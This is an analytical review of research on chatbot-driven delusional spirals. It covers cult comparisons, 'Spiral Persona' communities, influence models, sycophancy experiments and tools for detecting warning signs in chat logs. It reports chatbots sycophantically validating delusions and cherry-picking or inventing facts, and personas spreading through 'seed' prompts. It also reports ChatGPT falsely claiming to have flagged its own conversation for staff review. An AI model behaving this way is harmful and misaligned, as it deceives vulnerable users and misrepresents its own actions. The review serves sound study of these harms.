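Singer regarded the recruiter's hidden plan as central, and nothing in the logs suggests that a chatbot has one. Its maker may still benefit if people keep talking. Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026) argue in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* that training to maximize engagement has taught chatbots to draw users into familiar stories. AI companies often deny that they optimize for time spent, and transcripts can't show whether they do because they don't record what developers rewarded in training. Even if the argument is right, the comparison with a cult remains weak. The Unification Church needed recruits to accept Moon's teachings, whereas a company that wants more conversation has no reason to care which belief keeps it going.

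The 19 users came to believe in things as different as faster-than-light travel, hair that works as an antenna for consciousness and a new church that would unite figures from several religions, so chatbots don't teach a fixed doctrine either. These beliefs may share a kind of plot. Roine and colleagues read transcripts as literary critics would and found "masterplots", stock story templates with a role for the user, such as the brilliant inventor with an AI assistant or the machine that falls in love. Like Toner, they compare the process to improvised theater, but they point out that human actors also develop a scene through resistance and tension, whereas the chatbots mostly agreed. This is a close reading of a few notorious cases, so it cannot show how often ordinary conversations follow such templates.

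The most important difference is probably where the belief comes from. Lofland and Stark's converts came to accept their new friends' opinions, but in a belief spiral the chatbot often accepts the user's. That fits the finding from Claude that validation was much more common than fabrication. There are exceptions. One of the 19 users asked for mind-blowing insights about reality, and the chatbot supplied a physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the two then developed together. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) fits a model to chat logs to estimate how much the user and the chatbot each influence the other.

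A user can also leave a chatbot at any time without losing a home or an income. In 2023 the journalist Kevin Roose spent two hours talking to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which declared its love for him and told him to leave his wife. Roine and colleagues describe how he ended the conversation by asking it to go back to search mode and help him buy a rake. Its next reply was businesslike. Leaving was easy because Roose had no theory to defend and had told nobody that the chatbot was his soulmate. It may be harder for someone who has announced a discovery or quarreled with a brother over it, because closing the window doesn't undo the announcement or the quarrel.

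Because leaving is so easy, many people may begin a spiral and drop it within a day. Barker could count the workshop guests who lost interest because she had a list of everyone who attended, but no such list exists for chatbot users. People who lose interest in a grand theory after one evening have little reason to send researchers their logs, and the Claude study could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next. The proportion of users who resist is therefore unknown. In Barker's research, the equivalent figure did the most to discredit the popular idea of brainwashing.

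Finally, a chatbot can provide close bonds and intensive interaction, the two conditions for conversion that Greil and Rudy found indispensable, but not a group of other members whose example a newcomer can follow and whose doubts they can overhear. Some users have looked for such people themselves.

### Communities around "awakened" chatbots

In the spring of 2025, some Reddit users began saying that their chatbot had awakened. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, is based on her reading of hundreds, possibly thousands, of their accounts. She found almost nothing of the kind before January 2025 and a sudden surge at the start of April, mostly among users of GPT-4o. She calls the characters these chatbots adopted "Spiral Personas" because they wrote constantly about spirals, recursion and consciousness.

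In the typical sequence Lopez describes, a user introduces the persona on Reddit with a long manifesto that the chatbot has written. The two call themselves a "dyad", and the user's earlier interests disappear from the account. They then start a project, such as a campaign for AI rights, a website or a new forum. Many dyads spread "seeds", which are prompts that other people can paste into their own chatbots to produce a similar persona. Lopez tried a few of these on GPT-5, and they worked about half the time. Dyads also write "spores", files that preserve a particular persona so that a user can restore it later.

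Several features missing from a solitary spiral appear here. These users have a quasi-religious set of ideas, which Lopez calls Spiralism, and a vocabulary that includes alchemical symbols and titles such as "Flamebearer". They also try to spread the message, but unlike missionaries, they use seeds that act on the other person's chatbot, which then does the persuading.

It is less clear that they form a community. Many of the forums seem to have had around ten subscribers, with the founder writing nearly all the posts. People mostly wrote about their own AI and paid little attention to anyone else's. There is little sign of the friendships and daily contact that turned Lofland and Stark's sympathizers into committed members. They would be better described as a loose collection of pairs, each made up of a person and their AI, than as a cult.

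Some users were upset to find what they thought were their private insights in other people's posts. Lopez takes this as evidence that the themes arose independently in separate chats. If so, people who have never met could acquire a common doctrine by talking to the same model. But seeds were circulating at the same time, and public posts alone are not enough to tell whether the themes arose independently or spread between users.

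Lopez compares the personas to parasites because they benefit from behavior that often harms the user. One commenter on her post objected that this is like describing Christianity as an infectious text without mentioning that Christians believe it is true. People who think they have found a conscious being in distress have an obvious reason to help it, which the commenter calls misguided altruism. This explanation needs fewer assumptions and fits the older research on mission and significance. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay on the same phenomenon, describes the discussion of parasites so far as fairly descriptive and considers what the idea would predict.

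Lopez's evidence is her own reading of public posts, which she did not sample systematically. She names heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but did not compare these users with others. Her post is most informative about public events, such as OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o on 7 August 2025. Many people in these forums grieved as if a friend or lover had died, and a user campaign brought the model back within days. Their reaction is the best evidence so far that leaving a chatbot can mean a real loss, although these users had not chosen to leave.

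Others had already left on their own. According to Lopez, they most often left because the chatbot made a claim too blatantly false to accept. Most of the religious groups in Kelly's review similarly lost members when a prophecy failed.

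## Does the chatbot drive the escalation or follow the user?

In most of the conversations described so far, the user already half believed something and the chatbot agreed. The agreement may have strengthened the belief, or the user might have reached the same conclusion whatever the chatbot replied. Researchers had the same difficulty separating influence from selection with YouTube. For chatbots, they have used a statistical model of real chat logs, a mathematical model of a perfectly rational user, and experiments with thousands of volunteers.

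### Two accounts of the technology

One argument against blaming chatbots is that people had similar delusions about earlier technologies. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, the psychologists Per Carlbring and Gerhard Andersson observe that patients in different decades have believed they were receiving personal messages through radio, television or online platforms. On this view, the technologies gave the delusions their subject but did not cause the illness. Someone who now believes that ChatGPT is sending him coded instructions might have believed the same about his television in 1970.

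Mehta and colleagues describe another difficulty with blaming the chatbot. However bad an encouraging reply looks in a transcript, it did harm only if a different reply would have left the user better off. Contradicting a delusion often achieves little, so the user might have ended up just as convinced if the chatbot had argued back.

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) gives the chatbot a larger role. *Folie à deux*, French for "madness of two", is a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In the chatbot version, a user mentions a suspicion about his coworkers, and the chatbot agrees in a confident, objective tone. The user grows more certain and writes a more suspicious message, which becomes part of the context for the next reply. The paper claims that a chatbot can produce the messages of a partner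 who shares the delusion, without claiming that it believes anything.

Researchers tested whether a user and a chatbot can reinforce each other's paranoia by having one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play the user and another play the chatbot. Each conversation began with the user wondering why colleagues had not invited them to lunch. Across 300 conversations, more paranoid messages from either side predicted more paranoid messages from the other. But the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and the language model playing the user may have tended to agree. The simulation shows that two programs can reinforce each other's paranoia, which is weak evidence that the same happens between a person and a chatbot.

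The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Carlbring and Andersson accept that a technology that responds to its user may change the risk, and Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their own proposal speculative. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, take a middle position. They describe chatbots as "contextual modifiers" that may shape the onset or form of psychosis in people who are already vulnerable, but they make no causal claim.

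The accounts make different predictions about chat logs. If there is a feedback loop between the user and the chatbot, the chatbot's recent replies should help predict the user's next message even when the user's own earlier messages are known, but they should not if the chatbot only supplies the subject of a delusion.

### A model with four paths

Mehta and colleagues tested this on the 19 users whose logs Moore and colleagues had described. They used a language model to label whether each of 390,447 messages endorsed a delusion, meaning that the message's writer apparently believed something impossible or highly implausible. Jokes, fiction and hypothetical statements did not count. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6 percent of their messages and the users in 15.3 percent of theirs.

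The statistical model then estimates how much each delusional message raises the chance of later ones. Influence can take four paths: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, from the user's earlier messages to the user's later ones, and from the chatbot's earlier replies to its later ones. Each path has a running total, z, which grows when a delusional message arrives and shrinks with every turn:

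new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + number of new delusional messages)

The decay rate λ determines how quickly the total shrinks. A turn here means one message from the side being influenced. Each message is subject to two of the paths, one from the other side and one from the writer's own earlier messages, so the prediction for that message is:

log-odds of a delusional message = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance that the message is delusional divided by the chance that it isn't. Adding 1 to it multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The baseline α applies when there have been no recent delusional messages, and β is the strength of a path. All the totals return to zero when a new conversation starts. These are the estimates for a typical participant, with the average influence that each path had in the actual conversations:

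| Path | Strength (β) | Decay per turn (λ) | Half-life in turns | Average influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

To test for a loop, Mehta and colleagues refitted the model without the path from chatbot to user, so that the chatbot could echo the user but not affect them. This version fit the logs much worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with three degrees of freedom, where anything above about 8 is significant at the 5 percent level). The chatbots' replies therefore helped predict what these users wrote next.

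### How long one message matters

The user's influence on the chatbot is strong and brief, while the chatbot's influence on the user is weaker and lasts longer. After n turns, the influence left from a single message is β × e^(−λn), so the two are equal when:

5.68 × e^(−1.51n) = 1.25 × e^(−0.86n)

n = ln(5.68 / 1.25) / (1.51 − 0.86) ≈ 2.3

From the third turn onward, then, a delusional message from the chatbot has more influence left than one from the user. Converting the same estimates into odds shows how large these effects are:

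| Turn after the delusional message | Chatbot's odds of a delusional reply, after a user's message | User's odds of a delusional message, after a chatbot's reply |
|---|---|---|
| First | × 3.5 | × 1.7 |
| Second | × 1.3 | × 1.25 |
| Third | × 1.06 | × 1.1 |

In the model, when neither the user nor the chatbot has written anything delusional yet, the chatbot's next reply has a 7 percent chance of endorsing a delusion. One delusional message from the user raises that chance to 21 percent. One delusional reply from the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message will be delusional from about 5 to 8 percent.

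The chatbot's influence overtakes the user's only when both are close to zero. Added up over all later turns, one delusional message from the user has more influence on the chatbot (1.6 in log-odds) than one from the chatbot has on the user (0.9). On average, chatbots still influenced users more than users influenced chatbots, mainly because chatbots endorsed delusions almost twice as often. This ranking is uncertain, though, because the margins of error overlap.

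### The chatbot's consistency with itself

The clearest result in the table is how strongly the chatbots' earlier replies influenced their later ones. On average, this influence was nearly three times as large as any other in the table, and it stayed high for longer. In about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, it multiplied the odds of a delusional reply by at least 7.4. The influence of users' earlier messages on their later ones reached that level in under 3 percent of users' messages.

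This is because the influence decays slowly enough to accumulate. After one turn, a chatbot's delusional reply retains about three-quarters of its influence on the chatbot's later replies, so each new delusional reply adds to what remains from the earlier ones. After ten delusional replies in a row, the estimated chance that the next will also be delusional is 77 percent, even if the user has written nothing delusional in the meantime. The influence of a user's messages can't accumulate in this way, because more than three-quarters of a message's influence is gone by the chatbot's first reply.

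This makes sense because the context for each new reply includes the chatbot's previous replies, which made up most of Allan Brooks's conversation. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the push stops. They also note that public discussion has mostly blamed sycophancy, which in their model corresponds to the two paths between user and chatbot. If they are right, a chatbot that stopped flattering its user halfway through a conversation could still continue the delusional story it had already written.

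### Why prediction is not proof of cause

The method relies on Granger causality. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if it improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past can provide. Causes come before their effects, so a real influence should pass this test, but a series can also pass without influencing the other. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Similarly, a third night without sleep might make a user's messages stranger for days. If the chatbot's replies happened to change slightly sooner, they could help predict the change in the messages without having caused it.

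Two features of the study could also make influence look stronger than it was. The language model labeled each message using the three preceding messages as context, so it may have been more likely to label an ambiguous message delusional when the messages before it were. The statistical model also gives each participant one baseline for all their conversations. Someone may discuss a cover letter in one chat and faster-than-light travel in another. Delusional messages from both the user and the chatbot will cluster in the second chat because of its subject, and the statistical model can count some of this clustering as influence. The estimate of the chatbot's influence on itself, the most persistent of the four influences, seems especially prone to this error.

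The model treats every label as correct, although the labels are imperfect. When the program labeled a user's message delusional, a majority of human raters agreed in about two-thirds of cases, and the raters often disagreed with each other.

All 19 people in the study had severe episodes, so the estimates can't show how strongly chatbots influence users in general. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the decisive experiment, changing a chatbot's replies to see who becomes delusional, would be unethical.

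The study is still the best evidence that influence ran both ways between user and chatbot in these 19 conversations, but it doesn't show that the users would have stayed well with a different chatbot.

### Can a rational user spiral?

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested the common assumption that someone who spirals must be reasoning badly. They simulated a user who is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she changes her belief by exactly the amount the evidence justifies, given what she assumes about where it came from.

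In one of their examples, she is unsure whether vaccines are safe. They are, but she starts at 50 percent. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. She states an opinion. If she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70 percent chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot draws two facts, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 60 percent chance of favoring the truth and a 40 percent chance of favoring the false belief.
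3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply uses whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and may invent it.
4. She updates her belief, assuming that the reply was impartial.

Each reported fact changes her odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. One fact against vaccines raises her belief that they are dangerous from 50 to 60 percent, and a second raises it to 69 percent. She is now more likely to voice that opinion in the next round, which makes a sycophantic chatbot more likely to support it again. Once she has heard 12 more facts against vaccines than for them, she is over 99 percent certain that they are dangerous, which Chandra and colleagues call a "catastrophic delusional spiral".

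The study simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy. Simulated users almost never became certain of the falsehood with an impartial chatbot, but half of them did with one that was always sycophantic. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled some users, but fewer at every level, so agreement with the user made the effect of false information worse.

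The simulated chatbot supports whichever opinion the user has just expressed, true or false, without any plan to persuade. The user's initial drift is in a random direction. A chatbot can therefore drive an escalation by supporting whatever opinions the user expresses.

### Two remedies in the same model

Chandra and colleagues then tried restricting the chatbot to facts and warning the user. The warned user knows that some replies may be sycophantic but not how many, so she estimates the proportion as the conversation goes on. The table shows how often users became certain of the falsehood, compared with users of an impartial chatbot.

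| | Unwarned user | Warned user |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot may invent facts | Rises with sycophancy until half of users are misled | Much lower, but above the impartial level when 10 to 50 percent of replies are sycophantic |
| Chatbot reports only true facts | Lower than with invented facts, but above the impartial level from 10 percent sycophancy | Lower than for an unwarned user, but above the impartial level from 20 percent sycophancy |

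Restricting the chatbot to true facts offers limited protection because it can still choose which ones to present. Each of the two facts available to it has a 40 percent chance of favoring the false belief, so at least one will do so 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6²). A user who suspects that vaccines are dangerous will therefore see a true fact that supports her suspicion in 64 percent of sycophantic replies, compared with 40 percent of impartial ones.

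The warning works best against a very sycophantic chatbot. When nearly every reply supports the user, she notices the pattern and stops relying on the chatbot. Moderate sycophancy is harder to detect because some of the replies are informative. Cherry-picked facts are even harder to detect, so a sycophantic chatbot that cherry-picks facts misleads the warned user more often than one that invents things. According to Chandra and colleagues, Brooks eventually suspected that ChatGPT was being sycophantic, but he kept spiraling.

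Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. This is too pessimistic in one way, because the simulated user can't read a newspaper or consult anyone else, whereas Brooks got out of his spiral by asking a second chatbot. The model also leaves out the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier replies, which was the largest path of influence in the chat logs. The model shows that a spiral can happen without bad reasoning, but it can't be used to estimate how many real spirals happen this way.

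### Held beliefs and new ones

In both the ideal user's conversations and the real ones, the chatbot mostly supports a belief the user has already expressed. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared strengthening an existing belief with planting a new one. One language model played 3,309 characters based on real survey respondents, and another tried to make each character's beliefs more extreme over 30 turns. In one condition it targeted a belief the character considered important, and in the other it targeted something trivial, such as whether mountains are more inspiring than beaches.

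Both attempts succeeded, but reinforcing the important belief had a larger effect on every measure, including how much time and money the character would give to the cause. The targets were language models playing roles, so Seckin and colleagues say the results are not meant to show how vulnerable humans are. The difference is still a reason to run the comparison with people, because a similar result would help explain why a chatbot that rarely invents a belief could still matter.

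### What happens to real people in experiments

Researchers can measure how a short conversation affects ordinary opinions, though they can't ethically try to make volunteers delusional. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o after the researchers had told it to validate participants' views, told it to challenge them, or given it no instructions. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and health care.

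*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. Chatbots that challenged people made their attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to.

In the third experiment, some sycophantic chatbots offered facts that supported the user's side, and others offered only validation. The increase in extremity came from the one-sided facts, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment. This resembles Chandra's truthful sycophant, which misleads by choosing which facts to present. Participants also tended to regard the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, so many evidently weren't correcting for sycophancy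 as a warned user does.

The effects look larger when people discuss their own behavior. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 chatbots endorsed what users had done 49 percent more often than human advisers did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own for eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25 percent more "in the right" and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a single reply. The effect was no weaker when they thought the reply came from an AI than when they thought it came from a person.

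However, Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The 25 percent gap therefore combines any confidence the sycophantic chatbot added with any the critical one removed. It doesn't show what would have happened if participants had talked to nobody.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, made that comparison and found evidence of the opposite. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

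The ordinary chatbot favored the user's side, offering 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than people who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 percent of whom had predicted that chatbots would push such people apart. Making the chatbot more sycophantic reduced this convergence, but people still did not end up further apart than those who had no chat.

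Conlon and Schwardmann think users learn from the information in the replies and, on average, correct for the flattery. In support, they found that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than less frequent users. Frequent users may resemble Chandra's warned user, who discounts a source once she knows its tendencies. Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and enjoyed it less, which conflicts with the preference for sycophancy that Rathje's and Cheng's teams found.

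The results of these experiments may differ partly because the subjects did. An investment decision probably matters less to people's self-image than a quarrel with a partner does. The amount of sycophancy matters too. Rathje and colleagues saw attitudes become more extreme only after they instructed the chatbot to agree. No one gave ChatGPT that instruction in Brooks's case, but hundreds of messages praising his discovery may have had a similar effect on its replies.

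All of these conversations were short, so the small average effects are weak evidence of what happens after 300 hours. The effects might accumulate, or people might get used to the flattery and discount it, as regular users in Conlon and Schwardmann's study seem to. Averages can also hide a few people who react very strongly.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed people for longer. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, they ran five experiments with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. They report that sycophantic AI changed how users approached their closest relationships. The study was not about delusions, but a person who finds it more tiring to talk to a brother or a friend has fewer conversations in which someone might question a belief. If that happens in a spiral, the chatbot could strengthen the belief without adding any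 argument for it.

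## Which warning signs could be detected in a long chat history?

Allan Brooks's brother and friends knew about his discovery from screenshots and what he told them, but OpenAI had the whole conversation. A chat history preserves what both sides wrote and often when, so a program could search it for markers, which are features of messages or usage that might indicate a belief spiral. The program could examine single messages, the course of one conversation, or changes in one person over months. Most published work concerns single messages, although some of the most telling signs appear only over a longer stretch.

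### How an automated coder works

Companies with hundreds of millions of users can't have people read every chat, so they need programs to screen them first. The tool that Moore and colleagues built at Stanford for their 19 chat histories is a good example because they published its instructions and its errors.

For each code, the tool gives a language model one target message and the three before it. The model must judge only the target message, using the earlier ones for context. It writes a short reason, quotes the words that support it, and then gives a score from 0 to 10. The higher cutoff of 9 for the more serious codes produces fewer false flags than a cutoff of 7 but misses more real cases.

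If a chatbot writes that a user's theory will be taught for a thousand years, the coder would probably give the message a high score for grand significance. The score should be low if the user has just asked for a comic acceptance speech. But if the user made that request 20 messages earlier, the text given to the coder won't include it.

To test the tool, the researchers took 20 messages for each of their 28 codes. Ten were messages the coder had marked as matches, and ten were random. Three people judged each message without seeing the coder's answer. The coder agreed with the majority on 77.9 percent of the 560 messages. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

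κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coder said yes to 299 of the messages and the people said yes to 191. Two raters who said yes that often at random would agree on 48.9 percent of messages, which gives:

κ = (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) ≈ 0.57

The coder agreed with the people only slightly less than they agreed with each other (.566, compared with .613 on a similar measure). Some of its errors probably come from definitions that are hard for anyone to apply.

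The random half of the sample better shows how the automated coder would perform on a whole chat history. Accuracy was higher in that half, at 87 percent, but mainly because most random messages contain nothing to flag. People confirmed only 19 of the coder's 49 flags, and the coder missed 6 of the 25 messages that people considered matches.

For the two most serious codes, the researchers checked every flag in all 19 histories. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85 percent) and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts (62 percent). They did not read all the messages the coder had not flagged, so nobody knows how many it missed. Based on the 20-message tests, 80 percent of the flags for each code should have been correct. The confirmed share for violent thoughts was much lower, so the results for individual codes are only rough.

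### Which single messages are easiest to judge?

The coder did much better on some markers than on others. This table gives its kappa with the human majority, and each figure is based on 20 messages. A dash means the code does not exist for that side.

| Marker | Chatbot's messages | User's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic interest | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Mystical or "awakening" themes | 0.89 | 0.53 |
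| Treating the chatbot as conscious | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Endorsing a delusion | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Friendly bond | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Claiming to understand the user as nobody else does | 0.61 | – |
| Claiming an ability the chatbot lacks | 0.25 | – |
| Giving the user or the ideas grand significance | 0.24 | – |
| Loneliness or isolation | – | 0.90 |
| Suicidal thoughts | – | 0.80 |
| Violent thoughts | – | 0.80 |

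Five of these codes apply to both the user's and the chatbot's messages, and for four of them the coder agreed with people more closely on the chatbot's messages than on the user's. One likely reason is that the coder has to judge whether a user is sincere. A user who writes that he can see the future may be joking, writing a story or testing the chatbot. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to help the coder tell role-play from sincere statements. A chatbot's claim to be conscious is easier to assess, since a company can decide that its product shouldn't make such claims outside fiction, whatever the user believes.

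Checking the chatbot's replies also has practical advantages. Chatbots write most of the text, so there is more to examine. Flagging a reply doesn't label anyone as mentally ill, and the company can change the chatbot. Still, users' messages can be easy to judge when they are explicit. For example, the coder did very well at recognizing users who wrote that they felt alone.

Some markers that would be important according to the older research are among the hardest to code. The clearest example is claims of special status, which resemble the special mission that a cult gives its members. People confirmed only 4 of the coder's 13 flags for grand significance, and the three raters never unanimously flagged a message in the sample. The estimate that 37.5 percent of the chatbots' messages contained such claims is therefore probably too high.

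The coder's ability to detect rejected counterevidence is practically untested. None of the 20 messages in that sample reached the cutoff, and the human majority also found no matches, so the coder scored 100 percent without having to recognize a real case.

The Stanford list has no code for some other candidate signs, such as secrecy or a decision to stop seeing one's family, although former users have described rejecting their relatives' concerns. It also has no code for plans to alert authorities, which the researchers found in two chat histories by reading them. A program could probably recognize a request for a letter to a security agency, but it would also flag ordinary complaints and genuine whistleblowers.

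A company has an advantage over outside researchers because it knows what its chatbot can do. When Brooks realized he had been misled, he demanded that ChatGPT report itself. It replied that it had submitted several critical flags and that OpenAI's staff would review the conversation. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that it had no such ability. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, found the claim so convincing that he asked the company whether it was true. Claims about abilities had a kappa of only 0.25 in the Stanford test, but OpenAI could check this one against a list of the chatbot's functions.

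### Adler's test on the Brooks transcript

The classifiers that Adler ran on part of Brooks's transcript are programs that sort messages into categories. OpenAI published them in 2025 as part of its research with the MIT Media Lab. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues) describes how the first version works. Five broad classifiers check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. If any of these is detected, up to 20 narrower classifiers check for particular signs. Twelve of them are applied to the user's messages, six to the chatbot's and two to an exchange between them.

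Adler presumably used the expanded second version, because the 20 labels in the first don't include "unwavering agreement" or affirming the user's "uniqueness", the two labels that fit most of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

He concluded that anyone at OpenAI who used the company's tools could have seen the warning signs, Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. He told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI responded that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress.

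Adler's test shows that detection was technically feasible in May 2025, at least in the sense that an inexpensive program would have given this conversation very high scores. But the test included no ordinary conversations for comparison, so it doesn't show that the scores would have singled Brooks out. Phang and colleagues checked each of their classifiers on only a small set of examples, and recommend using the classifiers to describe patterns of use rather than to judge individual conversations.

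### The course of one conversation

A single flattering reply is harmless, so a program that looks for spirals has to combine many scores. The simplest rule is to flag a conversation if any message in it matches. Phang and colleagues used this rule in part of their work and acknowledge that it is biased toward false positives in long conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 100, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in n messages is:

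1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each message has an independent 1 percent chance of being flagged by mistake, a rule that flags any chat containing at least one flagged message would wrongly flag 13 percent of harmless 14-message chats and 87 percent of harmless 200-message chats. Since spirals tend to involve long conversations, such a rule would seem to work well even if it detected nothing except length.

It is more informative to ask whether the flags cluster. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) measures this with a ratio called lift:

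lift = chance of a flag right after a flagged reply / chance of a flag on any reply

If a chatbot claims a special bond in 10 percent of its replies overall, but in 40 percent of the replies that directly follow such a claim, the lift is 4 (40 divided by 10). The study found that flags for the same risk factor tended to recur in the next reply, and different risk factors tended to appear together in one reply. It concludes that one flag is not enough evidence of psychological harm, but that repeated or combined flags provide information that single replies can't.

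The conversations came from *DelusionEval* (2026), a test built from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals. The test presents 589 conversation histories from these transcripts to newer chatbots and checks their behavior against 16 codes. Current chatbots still show these behaviors, so a detector would have something to look for. But because every history came from someone who reported a spiral, the lift could be just as high in ordinary conversations. Flags may cluster simply because a conversation stays on one subject.

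The direction of change matters as well. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) had chatbots talk to simulated users with different psychological vulnerabilities and scored each reply for concerning behavior. The scores rose as the conversations went on, and rose more steeply when the simulated user had mania or psychosis than when the user had depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. The conversations fell into four groups:

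- In low-risk conversations, the score hardly changed.
- In gradual escalation, it climbed turn by turn.
- In early escalation, it jumped after the first turn and stayed high.
- In recovery, it rose and then fell.

A program that only counted flags might treat a recovering conversation like one that was still getting worse. One that looked only for a steady climb would miss early escalation, where the score is high almost from the start. The users were simulated, so real conversations may fall into different groups.

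Brooks's many requests for a reality check suggest looking for a series of failed checks, a marker that depends on both the user's and the chatbot's messages. Any one of his questions looks like good judgment, so a program would have to detect that he kept asking and got the same answer each time, with no new evidence between questions. No study has tested this marker, though it seems fairly easy to program.

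Fiction that turns into belief is harder to detect. In one of the Stanford histories, a user who had been discussing science fiction came to believe they were a character with supernatural powers. Another wrote stories about cosmology, asked the chatbot to play a prophet, and eventually identified it with one of the mystical beings in the texts. A coder that ignores fiction will correctly pass over the early messages. But when the user later writes about the same beings as real, the three preceding messages may not show that they began in a story. To catch the change, a program would need to record which names and ideas entered the conversation as fiction, and detect when the user stopped using phrases such as "in the story" or "my character". This could produce false alarms, because some novelists also drop those phrases once absorbed in a draft.

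### Change in one person over months

Spending more hours in the chat and using it at night are attractive warning signs because a company could measure them from timestamps, without reading private conversations.

There is better evidence for total use as a warning sign than for night use, but it concerns emotional dependence rather than delusions. Phang and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a 28-day trial with 981 people. In both, very heavy use went with more self-reported signs of emotional dependence. Heavy use may make people dependent, or dependent people may use the chatbot more, but heavy use could be a warning sign in either case. However, it would also flag the many people who use chatbots all day for work. Night use seems to be untested, and it would flag nurses on night shifts and parents of newborns.

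It therefore makes more sense to compare people with their own past than with other users. One simple measure is:

change = (this month's value − the person's usual value) / the person's usual month-to-month variation

Suppose a woman usually sends about 20 messages a month between midnight and 5 a.m., give or take 10. If she sends 80 this month, her score is 6. A night nurse who always sends about 80 scores 0.

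Even this measure needs care, because conversations in the Stanford histories didn't simply get longer over time. Fourteen of the 19 users supplied more than one conversation. For 12 of those 14, the longest conversation came in the first half of their history, and for one user it came within the first 2 percent. A program that looked for a gradual increase in length would have identified few of these people in time. These positions are based on the number of conversations rather than days, though, and some people may have kept using the chatbot for ordinary tasks after the spiral ended.

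A program could also track subjects across chats. It might detect that the same theory keeps coming up in unrelated conversations, or that a user who used to ask about recipes and football now asks about only one thing. One of the Stanford users pasted the same ritual text into many new chats to bring back a particular persona. This repetition would be easy to detect, but only by comparing sessions, since the text would appear only once in each.

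Little published research tries to detect belief spirals across sessions. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* proposes flagging single replies as a basis for monitoring over time, but its own analysis covers only consecutive turns. An OpenAI study by Phang and colleagues comes closer to following individuals. It tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months and calculated the share of each user's conversations that a classifier flagged. The classifiers look for signs such as affection and loneliness, so the method would need different markers to detect grandiose or paranoid beliefs.

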